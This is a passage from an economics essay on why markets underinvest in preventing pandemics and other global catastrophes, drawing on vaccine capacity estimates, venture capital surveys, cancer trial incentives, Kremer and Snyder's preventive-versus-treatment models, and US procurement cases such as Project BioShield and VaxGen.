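Castillo and his co-authors assumed that capacity for 3 billion courses a year was already in place. Dividing $17.4 trillion by 3 billion gives an average value of $5,800 per course. Capacity for another billion courses would be worth between $576 and $989 per course. Governments were paying manufacturers $6 to $40 per course.

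The average is so much higher than the value of extra capacity mainly because the first billion courses do the most good. Going from 1 billion to 2 billion a year shortens the wait by 32 months, while going from 3 billion to 4 billion shortens it by about five months. Countries can also get much of the health benefit by vaccinating a small part of the population, such as old people and health workers. So the fourth billion is worth only about $1,400 per course even if it is available as early as the rest. The remaining difference is due to delay, since new capacity would not be ready until April 2021, when it would be worth $989 per course, or July, when it would be worth $576.

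Sellers were charging $6 to $40, which was between 0.1% and 0.7% of the average value and between 0.6% and 7% of the value of extra capacity. The second comparison is more useful, because a company deciding whether to build another production line cannot charge for the good that existing lines already do. Counting only lost GDP, and ignoring illness and schooling, would halve the benefits and raise the second range to between 1% and 14%. These percentages are based on price, so profit was a smaller share of the value.

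The average-value shares are too low. The $5,800 is the value of the capacity to make one course a year, and in the model each unit of that capacity makes nearly two courses before 70% of the world has been vaccinated. Correcting for this nearly doubles the shares, to a little over 1% at most.

For extra capacity, even 7% may be too high. The world needs the same number of courses however many production lines there are, so another line mostly delivers them sooner. Castillo and colleagues point out that a manufacturer with a fixed order can save money, without losing revenue, by building a smaller factory and filling the order slowly. Such a manufacturer is paid nothing for speed, which provides almost all of the value of extra capacity. They recommend that governments pay for capacity directly.

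A manufacturer can at least withhold a vaccine from people who do not pay. It still collects less than the vaccine is worth, partly because vaccinating one person also helps people who are not party to the sale, who can go back to work or avoid infection. Public opinion also limits prices in an emergency. Castillo and his co-authors make this point about supplies such as glass vials, for which a temporary price increase might be needed to justify building a new factory. It presumably applies at least as strongly to vaccines themselves.

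### Ordinary innovators collect little too

Sellers normally collect only a few per cent of a product's value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. They captured around 7% at first, and competitors then eroded those profits by about a fifth each year. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

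Investors nevertheless funded a great deal of innovation in those decades, so a gap between social value and private return cannot by itself explain why they neglect prevention. COVID-19 vaccine makers, for example, built capacity for billions of courses while charging a tiny fraction of what the vaccines were worth, although governments had taken on some of the risk by signing contracts in advance. The gap still left the world with too little capacity.

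An investment is profitable only if the seller collects enough of its value to exceed the cost. Suppose a piece of software costs $10 million to develop and is worth $2 billion to its users. A seller who keeps 2.2% of that value gets $44 million, well above the cost. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and is worth $646 billion to Americans on their cautious assumptions, so a private seller would have to collect 62% of its value to break even. On their more generous assumptions it is worth about $8 trillion, and the seller would still need 5%, more than twice what Nordhaus's average innovator keeps. The required share would be lower if the calculation included benefits to other countries or only the best measures in the package, but a seller can collect almost nothing for most of those benefits.

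Nordhaus's figure comes from profits and productivity across the whole economy, so it does not show how the share varies between products, which is probably what matters most here. A mask-maker can charge each customer for the protection that customer gets, a vaccine-maker can charge for some of the benefit, and B612 could have charged for practically none. The public-good argument therefore explains Sentinel well, but it is a much weaker explanation for why an investor would turn down a company that makes better masks.

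### Does a high risk make prevention less valuable?

The benefit considered so far is the benefit to people alive now. Many philosophers think the full benefit is far larger, because survival would also allow an immense number of future people to live. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this reasoning conflicts with another belief these philosophers tend to hold, that existential risk is very high.

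The argument starts from a simple model. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and in each century there is the same chance, r, that humanity dies out. Adding up all future centuries, weighted by the chance of surviving to enjoy them, gives an expected value of

v(1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, the expected future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they are, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes v for the century itself and the value of everything afterwards. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the future that survivors can expect. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely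 is therefore worth only v, the value of one century.

Prevention is worth even less at high risk if it removes a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points is worth 0.5% of a century when the risk is 20%, and 50% of a century when it is 0.2%. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one doesn't help much either when risk is high. If their value grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, lowering this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century at a risk of 20% but 50 centuries at a risk of 0.2%.

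The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, and will be much safer if it gets through. Thorstad accepts that this could make prevention enormously valuable again, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, lowering this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same reduction is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

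Thorstad thinks Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model of growth gives one of the best explanations of why the risk would fall. In the model, as people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. A more recent version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, which Leigh describes in the Australian Treasury lecture, seems to meet at least part of this objection. In it, technology can raise the risk directly while also providing more tools and money for protection.

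Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner's result holds when society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety, but safety is a global public good, so we should expect countries to spend too little on it. The problem that keeps sellers from collecting the value of prevention could also prevent the dangerous period from ending.

Thorstad concludes that existential-risk mitigation may still be valuable, but not astronomically so. This conclusion leaves the case for spending more largely intact, since neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley count future generations in their figures. It matters more to donors who give for the sake of the distant future, some of whom might do more good by fighting poverty if Thorstad is right. It doesn't change an investor's calculation, because companies can't charge people who have not been born.

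## How investors judge market size and viability

A company that makes better masks can charge the people it protects, so the public-good argument gives investors little reason to reject it. They may still reject it because too few people seem likely to buy the masks, or because it would take too long to find out whether enough people would. Neither judgment depends much on how many lives the masks might save.

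### How large a market a fund needs

An illustrative calculation shows how a fund can reject a profitable company for being too small. Suppose a venture fund has $200 million to invest. A few companies produce most of a fund's returns, so its managers want each company they back to have some chance of returning the whole $200 million on its own. Suppose also that the fund will own 15% of the company when it is sold, that the buyer will pay seven times its yearly revenue, and that the company will have 15% of its market. The market then has to be worth

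fund size / (ownership × revenue multiple × market share) = $200 million / (0.15 × 7 × 0.15) ≈ $1.3 billion a year

For a fund's 15% stake to be worth $200 million, the company must sell for about $1.3 billion. At a price of seven times annual revenue, the company needs revenue of about $190 million a year. If it has 15% of its market, total market revenue must be about $1.3 billion a year, which matches the sale price only by coincidence. A company with revenue of $20 million a year might make its founder rich, but the fund's stake would be worth $21 million, about a tenth of what the fund is looking for.

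A hypothetical company sells protective hoods for use in a severe pandemic. Each hood costs $200 and lasts ten years in storage, so a customer brings in an average of $20 a year. The company would need 9.5 million customers, and the market as a whole would need about 63 million, or nearly a fifth of the American population. All of them would have to buy a hood before a pandemic began.

The hood could easily be worth its price. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any year and would kill one in 1,000 people without a hood. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American agencies use, the protection is worth $100 a year to each owner, five times what it costs. But someone who puts the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000 would value the same hood at $1 a year and not buy it. Even an investor who believes the 1% figure therefore has to guess how many customers believe it too.

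The company could instead wait and sell its hoods once a pandemic starts, when nobody needs persuading. At 1% a year, the chance of a pandemic during a fund's ten-year life is just under 10%. Venture investors accept odds like that, but they usually pay in stages and stop when a test goes badly. Here they couldn't test in year three whether a pandemic was coming in year eight, and the company would need money every year in the meantime.

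Sales made during an emergency are also worth less to a company's buyer. A buyer who pays seven times revenue expects the revenue to continue. If the buyer paid only twice revenue because sales would collapse after the pandemic, the company would need annual revenue of $667 million, in a market of about $4.4 billion, to sell for about $1.33 billion.

The required market size depends a good deal on the assumptions. A company with an unusual product may have few competitors, and if it captured 60% of its market, that market would need to be only about $320 million. Smaller funds can also accept smaller markets. According to Lerner and Nanda, the median American venture fund raised in 2019 had $80 million, and under the original assumptions it would need a market of about $510 million.

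But small funds can't ignore what large ones want. Lerner and Nanda point out that early investors often lack the money to support a company until it is ready for sale, so they depend on larger investors to take over. Institutional investors active in the United States raised $284 billion between 2014 and 2018, and the top 50 raised half of it. A small fund that likes the hood company therefore has to consider whether one of those 50 will want to fund it three years later.

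### What investors say they look for

Venture investors report giving more weight to a company's management team than to its market. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest survey of how they choose companies, with answers from 885 investors at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. Of these firms, 95% called the management team an important factor and 47% called it the most important one, while 68% called the market important and 8% called it the most important.

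The investors' own account may understate how much the market matters. The average firm considers about 100 companies for each one it backs, meets the managers of 28, discusses 10 among the partners and investigates about 5 in detail. A firm could reject a proposal with no obvious customers long before judging its founder, and the survey did not record why firms rejected proposals. The market's importance also varies with a firm's location and fund size. It was the most important factor for 15% of Californian firms and 5% of firms elsewhere in the United States, and for 11% of firms with larger funds and 5% of those with smaller ones.

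Gompers and his co-authors cite an experiment in which investors responded more strongly to information about a startup's founders than to signs that its product was selling. They also cite a study which found that companies that went public had changed their line of business less than their managers. Investors may therefore describe their own criteria accurately but still be mistaken about what makes a company succeed.

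A founder's contacts also affect whether a company gets funded. About 30% of investments came through the investors' professional networks and another 20% through other investors, while only 10% began with the company's own managers approaching the investor. A virologist developing a vaccine is therefore at a disadvantage if she has never met a venture capitalist, even if the market for the vaccine is large.

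The survey's clearest evidence that slow products are at a disadvantage is how few years ahead firms forecast. A fifth of the firms did not forecast a company's finances. The most common forecast covered three or four years, and only 3% of firms looked seven or more years ahead. Almost none of these forecasts would include revenue from a product that first sold in year eight.

These investors also need a much larger payoff if they have to wait longer for it. Those who set a required yearly return asked for 31% on average. At that rate, an investment grows to about 15 times its original value in ten years and more than 220 times in twenty. A preventive that takes twenty years to pay off would therefore need to return about 15 times as much money as one that takes ten.

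When investors decide what a company is worth, 86% consider how they will eventually sell their shares and 80% look at the prices of comparable companies. A company that makes software for screening DNA orders, for example, may have no close comparison, because few companies like it have been sold.

Investors can break these habits, however. About 44% of the firms said they often made investment decisions on gut feeling, and their forecasts were unreliable, since only 28% of companies met their projections. An investor who worries about pandemics therefore has plenty of room to back a company on conviction. The survey is also ten years old and probably over-represents successful firms, because it drew heavily on graduates of leading business schools.

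### Slow answers and the record of clean energy

Venture capitalists prefer ideas they can test quickly and cheaply. This largely limits their funding to what Lerner and Nanda call a "very narrow band" of innovations, mostly in software, where testing demand for a new product has become much cheaper over the past two decades.

The range of industries that venture capitalists fund has narrowed, as the history of Charles River Ventures illustrates. In the early 1970s, the firm put nearly all of its first fund, just under $6 million, into 18 companies, including ones working on an electric car, birth control for dogs and pig-farming systems. Fewer than half were related to communications, information technology or human health. By December 2019, about 90% of the firm's listed investments were in information technology.

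Patents show the same concentration. Between 2008 and 2017, 48% of the patents filed by venture-backed companies were in those companies' ten most common patent classes, compared with 24% for other applicants and their own top ten.

Venture capital has since become even more concentrated. AI companies received all but about $89 billion of American venture capital in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the AI money may have gone to products that reduce existential risk, such as monitoring tools, so the AI companies' share does not measure how much prevention received. But a general shortage of venture capital can't explain the neglect of prevention. Investors put more into American companies in those nine months than the roughly $450 billion that American venture firms managed when Lerner and Nanda wrote in 2020.

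Clean energy is a useful parallel because it too benefits many people who never pay for it, and investors have already tried it. Lerner and Nanda report what someone would have earned by investing in every American venture deal of a given kind between December 1991 and September 2019:

| Kind of company | Yearly return before fees |
|---|---|
| Software | 24% |
| Hardware | 17% |
| Healthcare | 13% |
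| Clean technology | 2% |

At these rates, $1 million invested for ten years grows to about $8.6 million in software and about $1.2 million in clean technology. A typical management fee is around 2% a year, so after fees, investors in clean-technology funds would have roughly broken even, or lost money once inflation is included.

Lerner and Nanda blame a combination of regulatory, technical and market risk. A new battery material may work in the laboratory, but nobody knows what it will cost to make in large quantities, and customers will want it only below a certain price. The investor therefore has to fund much of the development before finding out whether there is demand. Lerner and Nanda admit that their discussion of venture capital's limits is somewhat speculative, and a single average return can't separate the effect of slow testing from that of other causes, such as overpaying for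 the companies.

Prevention is in one respect harder to sell to investors than clean energy. A solar company sells electricity, which everyone already buys, so investors can look up the size of the market and worry only about the cost. They can't look up a similar figure for the hood company.

Some products that reduce existential risk can be tested quickly. A laboratory can measure how well a filter works in an afternoon, and software that screens DNA orders or monitors an AI model can reach its first customers within months. If Lerner and Nanda are right, venture investors should be much more willing to fund those products than a vaccine for viruses that nobody has discovered yet, and the label "existential risk" should make little difference.

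Biotechnology attracts venture capital even though its products are slow and expensive to develop. Lerner and Nanda attribute this to the system for approving and paying for drugs, which lets investors estimate what a drug will be worth if it passes its clinical trials. Investors know in advance what counts as passing and who will pay for the drug afterwards. A product meant to prevent an unprecedented disaster usually has neither a clear test of success nor a known buyer.

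Several remedies exist, with mixed records. Funds could last longer, but the institutions that invest in them resist this because they fear paying fees for decades to managers who turn out to be bad. Breakthrough Energy Ventures employs scientists who make investment decisions with its financiers, which may help it judge difficult technology. Corporate venture funds, which might seem more patient, lost 4% a year between 1993 and 2013 according to one database, while American venture funds in general gained nearly 30%.

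The best evidence is for small government grants. A study that Lerner and Nanda cite found that first-stage awards under an American programme for small businesses doubled a company's chance of getting venture capital later. The larger second-stage awards had no positive effect, although most of the programme's money went to them. This fits the idea that early tests are what matter, since a small grant can pay for the experiment an investor uses to decide whether to go on.

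### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Venture funds have a fixed life, so their impatience may be weak evidence about larger companies that can wait. *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) looks for the same problem in cancer research, much of which is done by established drug companies.

US regulators generally require evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer before they will approve it. That evidence can appear quickly in patients with advanced cancer, most of whom will die soon without a better drug. It may take ten years or more in patients whose cancer was caught early, and a trial of a drug to prevent cancer in healthy people can take even longer.

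Budish and his co-authors give two reasons why a company would avoid long trials. The company may be impatient, and even a patient company loses patent protection during the trials, because the patent term starts around the time of the discovery. A 20-year patent leaves 15 years of sales without competition if the trials take 5 years, but only 5 if they take 15.

The numbers of trials fit this account. According to The Journalist's Resource, about 12,000 trials were for metastatic cancer, which has spread through the body and has a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Just over 6,000 were for localized cancer, which has a five-year survival rate of 70%, and fewer than 500 were for prevention. *Do Firms Underinvest In Long-Term Research?* (2014), a policy brief by Budish and his co-authors, reports that American regulators had approved eight new lung cancer drugs in the preceding five years,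 all on evidence from patients with the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended these patients' average survival from 10.3 months to 12.3 months.

There are possible explanations other than long trials. Preventing cancer may be scientifically harder than treating it, and dying patients may want drugs more urgently than healthy people do. To isolate the effect of trial length, Budish and his co-authors looked at leukemia and lymphoma, which have good survival rates but short trials. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that regulators routinely accept white blood cell counts as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so researchers don't have to wait to see how long patients live. A measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters is called a surrogate endpoint.

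Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly forms of leukemia and lymphoma, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest. This difference suggests that long trials were the reason other less deadly cancers were neglected. According to MIT News, the researchers estimated that underinvestment in slow research led to the loss of 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone.

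The comparison between blood cancers and solid tumours is stronger evidence than the venture returns because the products are similar but the waiting times differ. It is not conclusive, since blood cancers differ in other ways that could have made drugs for them easier to find. It also can't show whether impatience or patent time lost during trials discourages investment more, because a shorter trial reduces both.

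A patent on a product that prevents an existential disaster could expire before anyone needs the product. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has only about an 18% chance of happening during a 20-year patent. Governments could fix that part of the problem by starting the patent clock later, though prices would then stay high for longer. A later start would not help a fund that has to sell its shares within ten years.

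Surrogate endpoints look more promising, and Budish and his co-authors thought that establishing more of them could greatly benefit cancer patients. Developers of preventives already depend on similar measures, such as the antibodies that a vaccine produces, or whether a monitoring tool catches an AI model that researchers have trained to misbehave. But unlike a white blood cell count, which doctors can check against how long thousands of patients lived, a surrogate for preventing extinction can't be checked against the real outcome, so investors and customers have to take more on trust.

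### Why a vaccine can earn less than a drug

The preventive's disadvantage discussed so far is delay. In *Preventives Versus Treatments*, Kremer and Snyder (2015) found another, which would remain even if a company could develop a preventive and a treatment instantly.

Kremer and Snyder show that a vaccine can earn less than a drug even if everyone is rich enough to pay for it upfront and perfectly rational. The common explanation is that patients buy drugs again and again, but a VoxEU article on their work points out that someone who would pay $100 a year for a drug for life should be willing to pay a large sum once for a vaccine that makes the drug unnecessary. In practice, many people don't have that sum or don't think that far ahead.

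In one example, 100 people are at risk of a disease that does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it. One company sells either the only vaccine or the only drug. Either product works perfectly and costs nothing to make, and the company has to charge everyone the same price. If each person has a 19% chance of catching the disease, each will pay up to $19 for the vaccine, and the company earns $1,900. If the company sells the drug instead, it can expect 19 people to fall ill and pay $100 each, which also comes to $1,900.

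Now suppose that 90 of the people have a 10% risk and the other 10 are certain to fall ill. The expected number of patients is still 19, so the drug seller still earns $1,900. But the vaccine seller has to choose between charging $100, which only the 10 high-risk people will pay, and charging $10, which everyone will pay. Either way, it earns $1,000. The drug seller doesn't face this choice because by the time people need the drug, they are all equally ill.

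The gap grows if risk is more unequal. If we add 900 people with a 1% risk and 9,000 with a 0.1% risk, each group adds 9 expected patients, so the drug now earns $3,700. The vaccine still earns at most $1,000, whether the company charges $100, $10, $1 or 10 cents, because each tenfold price cut brings in only ten times as many buyers. Economists call this pattern of risk a Zipf distribution, and Kremer and Snyder prove that a version of it is the worst case for the seller of a preventive.

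The lost revenue can distort what a company develops. In the 100-person example, suppose the drug costs just under $1,900 to develop and the vaccine just over $1,000. The company makes the drug, although the vaccine would prevent the same harm for nearly $900 less. If the drug instead costs slightly more than $1,900, the company makes neither, although the vaccine would be worth nearly $900 more than it costs.

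Kremer and Snyder then estimated the size of the effect for real diseases. For HIV, they used an American health survey that asked people how many sexual partners they had had. The average was 12.7, but a small number of people reported hundreds, so the risk was very unequal. In their model, a company with an HIV vaccine would do best to set a price that only 17% of people would pay. It would earn 26% of what a drug would. They repeated the exercise for human papillomavirus (HPV), a much commoner infection, and for heart attacks:

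| Disease | Preventive's revenue as a share of the treatment's | Same, allowing for differences in income |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 26% | 38% |
| Heart attack | 43% | 62% |
| HPV | 55% | 80% |

People at higher risk tend to be somewhat poorer, which narrows the gap between what they and other buyers can pay, so a single price suits more people. HPV does better than HIV mainly because it is so common. When a large part of the population will catch a disease, people's risks can't be extremely unequal.

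As a rough test of the theory, Kremer and Snyder looked at 58 diseases that American doctors must report. Where the risk fell mainly on an identifiable group, such as hospital patients or people who live in the tropics, companies were up to 40 percentage points less likely to have developed a vaccine, but no less likely to have developed a drug. This makes it harder to argue that companies avoided those diseases simply because there were too few customers.

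Preventives can earn more than treatments, as the case of polio shows. Only about 5% of infections cause any symptoms and about 0.5% cause severe nerve damage, and nobody knows beforehand how badly they will be affected. People with a similar risk will therefore pay a similar price for a vaccine, whereas after infection those with a mild illness will pay little for a drug. Companies developed a polio vaccine but have never produced a good drug for the disease, though the science may explain this as well as the financial incentives do.

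Even the HIV result reverses when the calculation covers the whole world. In *Preventives Versus Treatments Redux*, Kremer and Snyder (2018) accounted for national differences in both infection and income, and found that a vaccine seller would collect 44% of the benefit of eliminating HIV, compared with 38% for a drug seller. Incomes differ so much worldwide that the drug seller earns the most by charging a price that only about 4% of infected people can pay. This is close to what happened in the early 2000s, before subsidies for poor countries became widespread. The American figures are therefore evidence that preventives can earn much less than treatments, but not that they generally do.

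### Unequal beliefs about a shared risk

Kremer and Snyder did not study existential risk, so applying their work to it requires some inference. Their theory appears encouraging for anyone who wants to sell protection against extinction. Under their theory, a vaccine earns as much as a drug when everyone faces equal risk, and an engineered virus that could kill everyone threatens everyone to a similar degree.

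However, customers pay according to the risk they believe they face. Suppose 100 people each have a 19% chance of dying in the same disaster, and each would pay $100 to avoid certain death (an unrealistically low figure, chosen to match the earlier example). If 90 of them think the chance is 10% and the other 10 think death is certain, a seller who charges everyone the same price can earn only $1,000 from protection worth $1,900 at the true risk. Unequal beliefs therefore reduce revenue as much as unequal risks do, even though the average belief is correct.

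Beliefs about existential risk probably vary even more widely. Toby Ord thinks the danger is substantial, while many people have never thought about it. The revenue a seller would lose depends on how these beliefs are distributed. If a few people are very worried and each lower level of worry is proportionately more common, the distribution roughly follows the Zipf pattern and the seller loses most of the revenue.

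If people survive a disaster, disagreement about whether it could happen ends when it begins, as it had for pandemics by the spring of 2020. A company that sells treatments can wait until then to find buyers. Kremer and Snyder's full argument may therefore apply to global catastrophes, including the temptation to develop a treatment instead of a preventive.

Extinction leaves no patients, and so no market for treatment. No company will therefore neglect a preventive in order to develop a cure. But the preventive still brings in lower revenue, and no other product makes up for it. In the example above, if protection costs $1,500 to develop, no company will develop it, although it is worth $1,900.

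A company selling protection against pandemics might win customers by persuading people who underestimate the risk. By contrast, a person who really has a 1% chance of catching HIV has no reason to pay more, whatever the advertising says. Persuading people is expensive, however, and customers have good reason to distrust warnings from a company that profits from alarm. Rivals could also sell to the people the company had persuaded.

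An investor can't easily tell whether a few keen early customers for protection against an existential risk are the start of a large market or the only people who will ever be worried enough to buy. A year or two of sales usually settles this question for ordinary software, but sales of protection against something that has never happened could stay low for decades whether or not the danger is real.

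Subsidies can help with part of the problem. In the 100-person example, the company earns $1,000 whether it charges $100 or $10. If a government paid it $1 for each sale, it would earn an extra $10 at the high price and $100 at the low one, so it would choose the low price and protect everyone. Kremer and Snyder found that a small subsidy could have a similarly large effect in their model of a worldwide HIV vaccine. But the company would still earn only $1,100, too little to cover a product that costs $1,500 to develop.

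A buyer that purchases for a whole population could pay the full $1,900, but it may pay less if it bargains after the company has paid for its research. *When Is Prevention More Profitable than Cure?* (2013), an earlier version of Kremer and Snyder's work, considers an insurer or a government in this position. The company cannot recover its research spending by walking away, so the buyer can hold out for a low price. A company that expects this may never start the research. The problem can disappear if the two sides agree on a price beforehand.

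## When governments are the main customer

Protection for a whole population is usually bought by a government, and some kinds have no other customer. In the 2000s, for example, American health authorities did not recommend anthrax vaccine for civilians unless their work exposed them to the bacterium. According to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors, the licensed vaccine had two large users, the national stockpile and the armed forces, both part of the US government.

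Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. When that buyer is a government, a company has the advantage of needing to persuade only one customer, which can raise the money through taxes. But if the government no longer wants an anthrax vaccine, for example, the company can't sell it to anyone else, and a factory that makes only that vaccine loses most of its value.

### Before, during and after a crisis

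Governments' preparedness budgets are modest between crises. The US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response has about $3.2 billion for research, development and procurement in 2026 (ASPR, 2026). About $1.05 billion of that goes to BARDA, an agency that pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. A programme for "Disease X", a pathogen nobody has identified yet, gets $10 million, the same as in 2025.

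Federal health agencies set out their estimated needs in ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). The total for 2027 to 2029 is $53.3 billion, and they would get about $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota. The agencies have an interest in a high estimate, but the GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, points out that BARDA's money for newly emerging diseases has come mainly from emergency bills that Congress passed after outbreaks such as Ebola, Zika and COVID-19.

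Athey, Castillo and colleagues point out in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (2022) that demand rises sharply during a crisis, but political and social pressure holds prices down. Orders then stop when the crisis ends.

Suppose a company can prepare for a pandemic by building a spare production line for masks for $10 million. The line lasts ten years, and in a pandemic it could make 100 million masks, at 30 cents each, before demand collapsed. If the chance of a pandemic is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40%. To break even on average, the company needs to earn $25 million above production costs in that pandemic, or 25 cents a mask. It therefore has to expect a price of at least 55 cents, or more once interest is included.

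Each mask might be worth $5 to a hospital in a pandemic, so a government planning ahead would gladly promise 55 cents. But once the pandemic arrives, the company has already built the production line and would rather sell at 40 cents than not sell. An official who bargains the price down to 40 cents saves public money that can buy more masks. The company's expected profit is then only $4 million, which is less than the $10 million it invested. If it foresees this, it won't build the line, and the government won't have those masks to buy.

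Everyone in this example is acting honestly. The same official could sensibly want spare capacity before the pandemic and sensibly bargain during it. In practice, different officials often make the two decisions, because governments change and legislatures approve most spending one year at a time.

A government that companies distrust also has to promise more money. Suppose the company expects to get 40 cents if the government breaks its word. It will build for a promised $1 only if it thinks the chance of being paid in full is at least 25%. If it puts the chance at 10%, the government has to promise $1.90, more than three times what a fully trusted buyer would need to offer.

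### A mask maker that expanded

Prestige Ameritech, a mask manufacturer in Texas, has been through this cycle. In *Congressional Subcommittee Testimony*, its executive vice president, Bowen (2020), said that American factories made 90% of the surgical masks worn in the United States until 2004, when all the major sellers switched to imports. The company expected hospitals to switch back once they understood that foreign governments could divert the supply in a pandemic. BARDA staff visited its factory in 2007 and shared the concern, but they had authority only to study the problem.

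In 2009, as the H1N1 influenza pandemic spread, BARDA asked whether the company could increase production. The company bought an abandoned 222,000-square-foot factory, built more machines and tripled its workforce. McIntyre (2009), in *Prestige Ameritech to occupy former K-C site*, reported that the factory would supply hospitals and help the United States and other countries build stockpiles.

The new machines cost up to $1 million each and took about four months to build. By the time they were ready, the crisis had passed, according to Michigan Public's *Not Enough Face Masks Are Made In America To Deal With Coronavirus* (2020). Hospitals and suppliers had more masks than they needed and stopped buying for months. Bowen testified that hospitals had promised to stay with the company, but most went back to cheaper foreign masks. Prestige Ameritech laid off 150 people, cut pay and took on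 more investors to survive.

In Bowen's account, BARDA asked for more production, but hospitals promised to keep buying. The hospitals were the customers who left, so the government did not break a contract. Bowen thought a few extra cents per mask would have kept production in the United States. But a secure national supply is a public good, so no single hospital had much reason to pay extra for it. The government could have solved that problem by ordering masks itself.

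Bowen had a commercial interest in these warnings, but he was right about imports. In 2020 the Chinese government stopped 3M from shipping masks to the United States from its own factories in China, according to an expert interviewed by Michigan Public (2021). By early March 2020, Bowen had requests for up to 1.5 billion masks. The U.S. government wanted to buy half a billion American-made masks, but they would take months or years to arrive.

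The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Bowen was selling N95 masks, which filter out at least 95% of airborne particles, for 79 cents when he offered to mass-produce them for the government. Members of Congress understood that the government was paying as much as $5.50 elsewhere. Investors would have good reason to build spare capacity if they could count on $5.50 a mask, but much less if they expected to charge regular customers about 79 cents.

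### Project BioShield and the anthrax vaccine

Congress had already tried to give companies more certainty. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, it passed the Project BioShield Act of 2004 and authorised ten years of funding. The Act let the government sign a contract to buy a fixed quantity of a product at a fixed price, up to eight years before it expected the product to be licensed.

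The first and largest contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian biotechnology company, in November 2004. The government agreed to pay $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, enough for 25 million people, at $11.70 a dose. BioWorld reported that VaxGen's shares rose 17% in a day.

The government took on the risk that nobody would buy a working vaccine, but it would pay VaxGen nothing until delivery, so VaxGen still bore the risk that the vaccine would not work. Biotechnology companies called the period between a BioShield award and payment "the valley of death", according to CIDRAP's *VaxGen stops work on anthrax vaccine, seeks partner*. Large drug companies showed little interest in such contracts.

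The government signed the contract too early. Phase 2 trials, which test a vaccine in a larger group of people and help determine the dose, were at least a year from completion, yet VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years. An official involved in the award put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, but a senior person at VaxGen told the auditors that the company's own estimate had been 10% to 15%. Accepting may still have made sense for VaxGen, because even at those odds the expected revenue was roughly $90 million to $130 million, before development and production costs, and the company was counting on the government to relax the deadline.

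The government did relax it by two years in May 2006. But in November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves vaccines, stopped VaxGen's next trial because it doubted that the vaccine would stay potent. VaxGen missed the 18 December deadline for starting the trial, and the government cancelled the contract the next day, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). VaxGen later sold the vaccine to a rival, Emergent BioSolutions, for $2 million plus up to $8 million in further payments and a share of any sales, CIDRAP reported.

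The government had reasons to end the contract, because VaxGen's vaccine was unstable and the company had too few experts and too little money to fix it. But the government also changed its requirements after signing. Seven months after the award, the FDA first described its standards for using an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency. Officials at the institute funding VaxGen's research had assumed that a BioShield product would need to be about 30% of the way to a licence, but under the new guidance they thought it would need to be 85% to 90% of the way. The government had meanwhile bought 10 million doses of the older vaccine, and the FDA told VaxGen that its vaccine would be used only after those had run out.

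On the day of the cancellation, President Bush signed a law that created BARDA and let the government pay up to half of a BioShield award before delivery, as a company reached agreed milestones. This shortened the funding gap between early research and delivery by moving some of the development risk to taxpayers.

Emergent, which made the older vaccine, had a much easier time with the same customer. It already had a licensed product, and the government has to replace doses in the stockpile as they expire. GAO calculated that about $123 million of the vaccine would expire in 2008 and another $106 million in 2009. It saw this as waste that the government could reduce by passing older doses to the army. For a supplier, though, expiring doses lead to repeat orders, and a company can survive with a single buyer if those orders keep coming.

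### The cancellations of 2025

Moderna, which makes one of the main COVID-19 vaccines, won $176 million from BARDA in July 2024 and $590 million in January 2025 for mRNA vaccines against influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, including H5N1 bird flu. In May 2025, under a new administration, the government cancelled funding for this work. Moderna announced encouraging early trial results for the bird flu vaccine the same day. Fortune (2025) put the loss at $766 million, for both developing and buying the vaccine, but CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines* described the termination of only the $590 million award.

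In August 2025 HHS, the US health department, went further and began winding down BARDA's mRNA vaccine development. It counted 22 affected projects worth nearly $500 million. That total includes proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others that had not yet received an award, so the value of broken agreements was smaller. HHS also told the manager of BARDA Ventures, which buys stakes in young companies on the government's behalf, to stop investing in mRNA.

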